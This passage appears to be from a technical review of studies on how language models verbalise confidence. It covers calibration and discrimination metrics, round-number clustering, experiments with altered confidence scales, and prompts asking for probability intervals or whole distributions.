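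Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with how often a model gave its most common answer when asked the same question ten times. They used this frequency because most of the companies didn't release token probabilities, though later papers, including the one by Meyer and colleagues, cite the result as showing that stated confidence does better than token probabilities. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, stated confidence had the lower ECE in all five models (0.024 against 0.078 for GPT-4). The results were less consistent on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

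| Model | ECE, ten samples | ECE, one guess | ECE, four guesses | Selective accuracy, ten samples | Selective accuracy, one guess | Selective accuracy, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.711 |
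| Llama 2 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged as a user accepts more of them, starting with those of highest confidence. It depends on how well confidence ranks the answers and on how many are right.

When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, ECE fell sharply in every model. Selective accuracy barely changed in three of them and dropped in GPT-4 and Claude 2. Listing alternative answers seems to have lowered the stated probabilities generally without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

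Stated confidence still varied with the task and the prompt. When asked to use phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely" instead of numbers, both GPT models chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The adjustment was too small, since GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA was still 0.35 when it gave one guess with a numerical probability. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence in a second reply instead of alongside the answer, its ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340.

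In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues put eight sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, law and business ethics, to five models including GPT-3 and GPT-4. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3, with an average ECE of 0.18 compared with 0.52, but its average AUROC was only 0.63, compared with 0.51 for GPT-3, so even GPT-4's stated confidence was of little use for identifying wrong answers.

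One of their results shows how the two studies can both be right. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and stated 100% confidence in every answer, so its confidence didn't show which answers were wrong. Its ECE was still only 0.064, because its accuracy was so close to 100%. On a test where it got 20% right, stating 100% every time would give an ECE of 0.80.

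The same thing happened with GPT-3.5 on these mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10 but lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55. The ECE fell because accuracy rose toward the model's stated confidence, which stayed the same.

Asking for several guesses also had mixed effects in these tests. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on professional law from 0.40 to 0.17 but raised it on GSM8K from 0.10 to 0.20. Unlike on SciQ, it improved discrimination, with a higher AUROC on all five datasets. For GPT-4, the most consistent gains came from showing the model its answer in a fresh session and asking how likely it was to be correct. Repeated sampling helped GPT-3.5 more than any prompt wording. Agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.56 for a single stated probability.

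### Small open models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, small open models were far more confident than accurate on a hard test. The study gave five post-trained models with 3 to 7.6 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, under several wordings. The models got between 16% and 29% right, compared with 10% for blind guessing among ten options, and their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Adding the two figures for each model gives an average stated confidence of roughly 83% to 98%. These averages are higher than the "0.8" that the prompt gave as a format example, so the models were not merely copying it.

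The gap of 60 to 78 points comes from this one test. On four easier tasks, including sentiment in film reviews and school science questions, the stated figures were sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities and sometimes worse. Always stating the same high number would produce much the same pattern, because its error shrinks as accuracy rises. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, four of the five models changed little on MMLU-Pro. Llama's gap fell from 60 points to 32, but that figure comes from a single wording of the questions.

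Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, examined the spread of the reports. He registered his predictions in advance and put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek lines. He used greedy decoding and a plain request for a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the readable reports were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never reported a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

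Those two models gave no reports below 50, but their reports could still vary above it, so Cacioli slightly overstates the pattern by describing their output as a constant. AUROC across the seven models ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so the few reports below the ceiling carried some information. Only one model wrote out its reasoning, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces. Its confidence tended to be lower when its reasoning was longer, even after correcting for question difficulty.

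*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar result for Gemma 3 4B on a larger sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The untrained baseline answered 57.2% of them correctly, but 97.7% of its confidence reports were at the ceiling. The reports distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's output probabilities at the first token of its reply. This model's output probabilities therefore held information about correctness that its stated confidence mostly lacked.

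### Larger and newer models

The reports of larger models tend to vary more usefully. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional subjects. He calls them frontier models, but they range from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave a letter and a number from 0 for a pure guess to 100 for certainty. A pure guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so this isn't strictly a probability scale. That matters little here because Cacioli used the AUROC, a measure he took from the signal-detection approach to human confidence, which depends only on the order of the numbers.

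The AUROC was 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, and 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's eight models all scored at least 0.708. GPT-5.4, though recent and capable, scored only 0.649. On average, confidence was most informative on applied subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Cacioli suggests that a model may have a clearer signal of whether it has retrieved a fact than of whether a chain of plausible steps has gone wrong, but he didn't test this. Individual models' profiles across subjects were too unstable to compare.

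Cacioli screened both sets of models for uninformative confidence. A model failed if it gave high confidence to at least 95% of its errors, or low confidence to at least half of its right answers. All seven small models failed on TriviaQA, while 28 of the 33 passed on MMLU. These results are not fully comparable because "high" meant 50 or more in the first study and 90 or more in the second, so a report of 80% counted as high in the first but low in the second.

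Models still reported high confidence in most of their wrong answers. In the Atlas data, Opus 4.1 gave a confidence of 70 or more for 80 of its 86 errors, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so for all 135 of its errors. Later Opus models reported lower confidence when they were wrong. On the confident errors by Opus 4.1 that Opus 4.5 repeated, average confidence fell from 89.1 for Opus 4.1 to 81.2 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7's confidence averaged 71.5 on 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 had got right.

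A higher AUROC can come from fewer confident errors rather than from lower confidence in wrong answers. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. When the newer model was wrong, it was about as confident as the older one had been, with an average confidence of 90.8 on the 32 questions that only it got wrong.

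Meyer and colleagues report the best discrimination of all these studies. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and had each model return its answer and confidence together in a structured format. After they checked the marking and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek was right 90.9% of the time and Sonnet 91.9%. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.048. Agreement with three further samples had much lower AUROCs, 0.765 and 0.790. This reverses the order Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but Meyer and colleagues used different questions and fewer samples.

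These figures rest on nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Sonnet. With nine errors, moving one from below every right answer to above every right answer would change the AUROC by 0.11. Results were less encouraging in a small test on longer text, in which DeepSeek wrote five biographical claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Confidence averaged 91.9% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83.0% for the five it contradicted.

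Models usually give a high probability for a single answer. Many small open models give nearly the same number every time. The better large models give lower numbers when the answer is doubtful, but their averages for wrong answers are still mostly far above 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. None of these studies found a model that habitually wrote 50%.

### Unreadable replies and wrong labels

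One apparent exception came from a software fault. In the first version of the Atlas, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had unusually variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530, which Cacioli presented as a distinct way for confidence to fail. But his program entered 50 whenever it couldn't find a number in a reply, and it had done so for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. GPT-oss-120B never wrote 50 itself, so a recorded 50 can't be taken as a fifty-fifty report without checking the raw reply. After the correction, the model's AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 remaining answers, though those answers may not be typical of the full set.

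Most programs drop unreadable replies instead of filling them in, which also causes problems. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film reviews under one wording of the task but for 94% to 99% under three others, even though the request for confidence was identical. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the share under the first wording rose to 32%. The researchers excluded every combination of model, task and wording with less than 80% readable replies, so each model's MMLU-Pro average comes from only two or three wordings.

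Missing or unreadable confidence reports can also bias the results. In Cacioli's study of seven small models, 18.8% of correct replies had no readable confidence, compared with 10.1% of wrong ones. Dropping these replies makes the models look less accurate than they were and can exaggerate their overconfidence. He also tried a prompt with ten verbal categories, and five of the models that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly fell below 5%. The instruction referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one and forbade any explanation, which may be why so many replies failed to answer the question.

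Marking errors matter most for accurate models, which make few real mistakes. Automatic matching against the reference answers gave accuracies of 86% for DeepSeek Flash and 88% for Claude Sonnet 5. When Meyer and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong by hand, they found that seven were correct. In one case, the reference answer for the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors was ten, but the model had correctly answered eight. If a model answers such a question correctly and gives a probability of 98%, the marking error makes it wrongly appear overconfident.

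### What a high number leaves open

Even with clean data, this experimental design can't show why a model wrote 95%. The model may be imitating how people talk about confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, since people also favour high, round figures. It may be responding to the prompt, which often asks for its "best guess" and gives a sample number. Or it may have strong internal support for its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

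Overconfidence alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A model that repeats the same wrong date in every run and writes 98% may be reporting its own state faithfully. Some real errors look like this, since all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. The small models' MMLU-Pro errors look different because the stated probabilities were far above the token probabilities for the same answers. Habit or wording is the more likely explanation for those errors, though the conflict between the two outputs doesn't prove which is closer to the model's uncertainty.

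Variation in reported confidence doesn't prove that models are assessing themselves. Averaged over Cacioli's seven small models, confidence was lower on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50. He takes this as a sign that the models contain information about individual questions that is mostly not reflected in the number they write. But the wording of an obscure question may be enough to reveal its difficulty.

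Changing the prompt while keeping the answer fixed gives some idea of how much the wording affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues asked their two models to rate answers they had already given, then reworded the request and also asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. After conversion to the same scale, stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. The timing of the request also mattered. On the same questions, DeepSeek's confidence was close to its accuracy when given with the answer, but it was underconfident when asked in a second reply, averaging 77.6% for answers that were right 90.9% of the time.

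Asking for a decision instead of a number can also change the results. Twenty of the Atlas models had also taken a test where they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. Across the 20 models, Cacioli found no correlation between discrimination on the two tests. The tests also used different questions, so this result can't be attributed to the format alone, but a good score for stated confidence on one test is weak evidence of how a model will handle uncertainty elsewhere.

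The design also leaves out the probabilities the model might give the other options. If the model writes 70% for option A, it might give the remaining 30% to B, which would mean it had narrowed the question to two candidates, or it might split the 30% evenly among B, C and D because it can't distinguish between them.

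## Experiments that change the scale or restrict the range

A model that writes 95% after most of its answers may have strong internal support for them, or it may just default to the numeral 95. Changing the scale helps to tell which. On a scale from 0 to 20, a model that converts an estimate into a number should write 19 where it used to write 95, but a model that just repeats a numeral can't make that conversion.

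Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, compared 13 scales. They tested six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models from Meta (Maverick and Scout) and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, at temperature 0. The prompt then asked for a whole number between a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$, where $l$ meant no confidence at all and $u$ meant absolute certainty. Only the two bounds changed from scale to scale. To compare the scales, the researchers converted each reported number $c$ to a value between 0 and 1:

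$$\hat{c}=\frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

A 95 on the scale from 0 to 100 and a 19 on the scale from 0 to 20 both become 0.95. The paper's calibration figures use this as a probability scale, though, like the scale in Cacioli's Atlas, it isn't strictly one.

### Clustering on the ordinary scale

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models' reports were concentrated on a few figures, a pattern called round-number clustering. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78.2% (Maverick) and 92.1% (Gemini) of its reports. The most common value was 100 for Gemini (68.4% of its answers) and Qwen3-30B, 95 for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, and 90 for both Llama models. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of reports were multiples of five, which make up a fifth of the scale.

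The values the models used most often were also too high. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it marked 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it marked 95. Dai and Wang found that the entropy of a model's reports ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits across models, compared with 6.66 bits for an even spread over all 101 values.

Some of these figures can't be right. The paper gives an entropy of 0.98 for Gemini's reports on MMLU, but its other figures imply a higher value. Gemini wrote 100 for 66.1% of the questions, and its three most frequent values made up 91.5% of its reports. Grouping the reports into just three categories (100, the next two values together, and everything else) already gives an entropy of 1.20 bits, and distinguishing more values can only raise it.

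A larger problem is that Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is higher than its answers allow. Out of every 1,000 answers, Gemini gave 684 the highest possible figure, 100, and about 540 of those were right and 144 wrong. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so 240 right and 76 wrong answers had lower figures. Even if those lower figures ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the AUROC would be only 0.57, because most of the wrong answers were marked 100. Averaging over the question sets doesn't explain the difference, since the same calculation for each set gives limits between 0.58 and 0.64.

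The accuracy on GSM8K is also oddly low. GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the problems in this study, while Xiong and colleagues found that the much older GPT-4 solved 93.6%. Grading errors could explain the low figure, and they would also make the models look more overconfident than they were.

These discrepancies weaken any conclusion that depends on small differences between scales. The clustering has independent support from Cacioli's seven small models, which also gave mostly a few values near the top of the scale.

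### Two meanings of meta-d′

To compare scales, Dai and Wang rely mainly on a ratio from psychology called M-ratio. It expresses how much of the information behind a person's choices also shows up in their confidence. In its standard form, the measure starts from a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. If $H$ is the share of positive sentences that a person calls positive, and $F$ is the share of negative sentences that they wrongly call positive, their sensitivity is

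$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Someone with $H=0.84$ and $F=0.16$ has a $d'$ of about 2. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the person's confidence ratings. Researchers usually find it by fitting a statistical model to those ratings. M-ratio is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the choice.

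*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the standard version to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. M-ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. In one case, Mistral used essentially only two of the five ratings, yet its M-ratio still showed substantial sensitivity, so confidence ratings that cluster on a few values can still be informative.

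The measure in *Beyond 0–100* has the same name but a different definition. Dai and Wang count a report as high confidence if its converted value exceeds a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. They then compute

$$\text{meta-}d' = z(H_2)-z(F_2)$$

where $H_2$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F_2$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. If 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones pass the cut-off, the result is about 1.28. *How to measure metacognition* calls this quantity type 2 $d'$. It measures discrimination at one cut-off, without the fitted ideal observer.

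The denominator causes more trouble, because most of the questions have no natural equivalent of "positive" and "negative". Dai and Wang therefore calculate $d'$ from confidence and correctness too, using a different cut-off, so their ratio compares two cut-offs on the same data. Cacioli (2026) dropped M-ratio from his analysis of open questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for this reason. He argues that such a ratio stays near 1 by construction and mainly reflects whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones. In his data on four small models, where token probabilities served as confidence, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with that difference in spread.

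Dai and Wang's M-ratios therefore can't show what share of the available information a model uses. They may still show that discrimination changed, but they depend on a fixed cut-off. "Above 0.9" means 91 or more on the scale from 0 to 100, 19 or 20 on the scale from 0 to 20, and only 5 on the scale from 0 to 5. A ratio can change because a numeral the model often uses has moved across the cut-off, even if the reports rank the answers as before. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on rank.

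### Coarser and finer scales

With those reservations, the scale from 0 to 20 did best. The averages include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B, which Dai and Wang added for this comparison.

| Scale | Average meta-$d'$ | Average M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

All seven models had a higher ratio on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). Task accuracy hardly changed. The advantage persisted at higher temperatures in the two models tested, and in GPT-5.2 when the prompt gave it the role of a calibrated forecaster.

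ECE on MMLU was also only slightly lower on the shorter scale when each bin held the same number of answers. It fell from 0.051 to 0.048 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.078 to 0.075 for Maverick. With bins of equal width, it fell from 0.082 to 0.054 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.115 to 0.082 for Maverick. Most of that larger improvement came from the choice of bins, since clustered reports leave most equal-width bins nearly empty.

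Round numbers were less common on the short scale. On MMLU, multiples of five fell from 94.2% of GPT-5.2's reports on the long scale to 61.3% on the short scale. Dai and Wang also looked at the output layers of Maverick and Qwen3-235B at the point where each model writes its confidence. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability in Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen on the long scale, compared with 67.3% and 69.8% on the short scale.

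The researchers take this as evidence that clustering comes from how often numerals appear in training text. The token probabilities correlate closely with the written reports, but this is weaker support than it may seem, because a model picks its written number from those same probabilities. The researchers didn't compare the probabilities with the frequency of numerals in training data. They attribute the drop on the short scale to a shortage of round numbers, but multiples of five make up 5 of its 21 values, a slightly larger share than on the long scale. The token probabilities do show that round-number clustering is present before sampling and that the wording of the scale affects it.

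### The translation test

Restricted and unusual ranges make it possible to predict what an unchanged estimate should look like. If a model has an internal estimate $q$ and follows the instruction, it should write

$$c=l+q(u-l)$$

rounded to a whole number. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model ignores the new range and keeps writing 95.

| Range | Estimate of 0.5 | Estimate of 0.9 | Converted value of an unchanged 95 |
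|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 90 | 0.95 |
| 60 to 100 | 80 | 96 | 0.875 |
| 14 to 86 | 50 | 79 | 1.125 |
| 3 to 38 | 20 or 21 | 34 or 35 | 2.63 |

In Dai and Wang's experiment, raising the scale's lower bound to 20 made little difference. With a lower bound of 60, M-ratio fell in all six models, for example from 0.92 to 0.69 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 in Qwen3-30B. Dai and Wang conclude that the models kept their reports near the top of the new range instead of spreading them across it.

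On the ordinary scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4 points. In the new range, from 60 to 100, they covered about 3. They would have covered about 5 if the model had rescaled its estimates in proportion, and still 12.4 if it had kept writing its old figures.

GPT-5.2's calibration also suggests that its stated figures rose. An unchanged 95 would count as 0.875 on the new range, which is closer than 0.95 to the model's 81% accuracy, so its ECE would probably have fallen if it had kept its old figures. Instead, its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

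One possible explanation, which Dai and Wang didn't test, is that the models rescaled their estimates and then rounded them. Estimates of 0.95 and 1 should become 98 and 100 on this range, but a model that rounds to multiples of five would write 100 for both. Discrimination would then fall even though the estimates hadn't changed.

The range from 3 to 38 caused the most errors. The share of replies that fell outside it by more than 5% of its width ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. Multiples of five still made up 58.3% to 68.4% of reports, although they are only seven of the 36 permitted values.

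Gemini wrote 100 for 68.4% of answers on the ordinary scale. Each of those should become 38, which isn't a multiple of five, so if Gemini had translated every report, at most 31.6% would have been multiples of five. The actual share was 65.2%, so at least a third of its reports differed from the translated value. Qwen3-30B also exceeded its limit, with 68.4% multiples of five against a maximum of 44.2%.

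An even simpler change had a similar result. When the prompt set the top of the scale at 97 instead of 100, a model that was certain only had to write 97. Yet 93.8% of Gemini's reports were still multiples of five, so it rarely wrote 97. It may have written 95 instead, or sometimes 100, which the paper's 5% tolerance doesn't count as a violation on this scale.

Three other unusual ranges (0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 7 to 79) had milder effects. The share of reports that were multiples of five fell to between 68.5% and 82.6%, at most 6.5% of replies were outside the range, and M-ratio fell by 0.06 to 0.10.

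### What failure to rescale shows

If a model's stated confidence translates poorly to a new scale, that is evidence that the written number depends on more than an internal estimate. The model might still have an estimate but write the nearest familiar number, or use "95" to mean 95%, as most text does, despite the instruction that 60 means no confidence.

The second explanation accounts for only part of the evidence. A model that always read numerals as percentages would often have written 90 or 95 when the range was 3 to 38, but most replies stayed inside the range. When the range was 60 to 100, such a model would also have kept the spread of its old reports, but GPT-5.2's spread changed.

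GPT-5.2 also handled a reversed confidence scale on MMLU, where Dai and Wang defined 0 as certainty and 100 as no confidence. Its M-ratio fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If it had kept writing 95 for the answers it was most confident in, it would have been reporting almost no confidence in them. So the model can use the definitions of the endpoints, at least when the endpoints are familiar round numbers.

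The remaining discrimination between right and wrong answers is better evidence of an internal signal than the stated numbers. If a model gave the same number for every question, right and wrong answers would pass any cut-off equally often, and meta-$d'$ would be zero. Meta-$d'$ was between 0.85 and 1.38 on the range from 60 to 100, and between 0.78 and 1.45 on the range from 3 to 38. The problems with the paper's figures make the exact values doubtful, but the standard measurements by Servajean and Servajean also show that stated confidence can be informative when a model uses only a few ratings.

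That information could come from the wording of the question, which can reveal its difficulty, rather than from the model assessing its own answer. The model could have an internal signal even if discrimination were zero. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, Cacioli found a gap between output probabilities and written confidence.

### Do restricted ranges make reports flatter?

These experiments don't show whether restricting the range makes a model's distribution over the options flatter or less flat, because Dai and Wang asked only for confidence in one answer. A prompt that caps the probability of each listed response is different because it restricts a whole distribution.

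The experiments do show that changing the range can narrow or widen the spread of single reports across questions, depending on the range. Reports bunched more tightly when the range was 60 to 100. When it was 3 to 38, the paper's entropy figure rose in all six models, for example from 0.95 to 1.21 in Gemini. It rose more on the 0 to 20 scale, from 1.48 to 2.85 in GPT-5.2 on MMLU, even though that scale has far fewer values. The entropy figures are unreliable, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. A rise also doesn't mean that a model was hedging, since it could come from writing 17, 18, 19 and 20 equally often on the 0 to 20 scale.

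### Lower and upper probabilities

A prompt can also ask for a range of probabilities, which addresses an ambiguity in flat answers. A person who gives England and Wales a 50% chance each may have studied both teams and found them evenly matched, or may know nothing about either. The theory of imprecise probabilities distinguishes indifference from ignorance by giving each outcome a lower and an upper probability. The informed person might say 45% to 55% for each team, and the uninformed one 5% to 95%.

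In *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models for such intervals. Their prompt defined the lower probability of an answer as the smallest plausible value and the upper probability as the largest defensible value. A program repeated the request if the lower probabilities of all the candidate answers added up to more than 1, as they would if a model gave each of four options a lower probability of 50%.

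For a single answer, the researchers used the width of the interval as their measure of uncertainty about the probability. For a whole set of candidates $y$ with lower probabilities $\underline{p}(y)$, they used

$$1-\sum_y \underline{p}(y)$$

which is an upper bound on the exact measure. In the football example it is 0.10 for the informed person and 0.90 for the uninformed one, although both would give 50% if asked for one number.

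To test whether models could make this distinction, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini use examples to work out a rule for scrambling letters. They randomly changed some letters in the examples to lower case. More examples let the model learn more about the rule, but no number of examples could remove the noise from the random changes. With 80 examples, more noise raised the uncertainty in ordinary single-number reports but left the interval measure largely unchanged. When the noise stayed constant and the number of examples grew, the interval measure fell along with the model's errors, while the single-number reports remained too uncertain.

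This is a rare example of a model stating too little confidence, but the grading may be partly responsible. The researchers ignored capitalization when they checked the answers. If the model treated capitalization as part of a correct answer, its low confidence was reasonable.

On ordinary questions, the intervals helped one model more than the other. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, with 200 questions per set and five repetitions. MAQA and AmbigQA are collections of open questions, and the results cover only those with one accepted answer.

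| Questions | GPT-5, single number | GPT-5, interval width | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single number | Gemini 2.5 Pro, interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.713 |

For GPT-5, the differences are about the same size as the variation between repetitions. The gains for Gemini are larger, but interval width is related to ordinary confidence. An answer with a lower bound of 95% can have an interval at most 5 points wide, so a model that gives its best answers high lower bounds will also give them narrow intervals.

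On AmbigQA, the models chose the answer whose probability interval had the highest lower bound more often than they chose the answers selected by the other decision rules that Yang and colleagues tried. This is some evidence that the lower bounds are related to behaviour.

The method could show whether a flat report reflects ignorance, but these experiments don't settle that. A direct test would ask for intervals on questions where a model gives every option the same single probability, then check whether the intervals are wider when the model lacks relevant knowledge. The model also generates the intervals as text, so they may follow default patterns, such as a standard width of ten points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reports are roughly rational, which they can't fully verify.

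### Words in place of numbers

A model can express a probability in words such as "likely" instead of numerals, but a researcher who wants a number then has to convert them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 best matched each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model about each expression ten times and compared the results with an older summary of 20 studies of people.

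The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers almost matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were higher for most other expressions. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 in the models and 37 in people. In earlier studies, some people had placed this word near zero and others near 50. The prompt may also have moved the models' answers toward the middle, since it described 50 as a coin flip.

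This study measured which probabilities the models associate with the words, not the models' confidence in their answers. Its findings still matter for studies that collect confidence in words. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader does, the reader will underestimate how likely the event is, even if the model's estimate was accurate.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word represented. They used 26 different starting numbers and 150 trials per model. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, 4.5 points. Four smaller models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) had average errors above 25 points, larger than the error expected from answering 50 every time.

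Some of this error is unavoidable when a model returns only a few different numbers. With $k$ evenly spaced values, the average error can't fall below $25/k$ points. GPT-5.4 returned nine different values, so its minimum average error was 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0. The 19 models returned between 8 and 23 different values, so using words didn't remove the clustering, and the models lost detail in their choice of words instead.

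Asking for an explanation usually made a model's numbers more consistent, but it also produced a few clear failures. When GPT-5.4 nano explained its number for "impossible", it sometimes answered 50%, citing the lack of further context in the prompt, and at least once answered 90% after reversing the scale. The 50% answers are real fifty-fifty reports that the word "impossible" does not justify. They come from one small model on one expression, with only ten runs in that condition.

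If a model describes its confidence with the word "possible," a researcher will record 37% using the average probability people assign to that word, or 51% using the average models assign to it. Using the models' average might therefore produce many answers near 50%, even if the replies contain no numbers.

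## Experiments that ask for a whole distribution

Researchers can ask a model for the probability of every option, which shows how it divides the probability left over from its top answer among the other options. This is also the most direct way to see whether models default to an even split.

### Measuring flatness

The entropy of an even split grows with the number of options, from 2 bits for four options to 4 bits for sixteen. To compare questions of different lengths, one can divide the entropy by its maximum:

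$$F=\frac{H}{\log_2 k}$$

where $k$ is the number of options. $F$ is 1 for an even split and 0 when one option has all the probability. Here are four ways to answer a question with four options.

| Stated distribution (%) | Entropy (bits) | Flatness $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

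The favourite has a 70% probability in both of the last two rows, but only the last row narrows the question to two candidates. A value near 1 doesn't rule out a real preference, since the first option in the second row is four times as likely as the last.

A flat report can be correct, so showing that a model is hedging also requires a reference distribution to compare the report with. $F$ ignores which option has which probability, so a model that puts 70% on the wrong answer gets the same value as one that puts 70% on the right answer.

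Several of the experiments below average repeated replies, which makes distributions look flatter when the replies favour different options.

### Numbers that must add up to one

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared three prompts. The first asked for an answer and its probability, the second for two guesses with a probability each, and the third for all the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. For the third prompt, they took the most probable answer as the model's answer. The table gives the ECE on three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical.

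| Model | One probability | Two guesses | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |

Discrimination also improved between the first and third prompts. AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760 in GPT-4.1, but only from 0.658 to 0.670 in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

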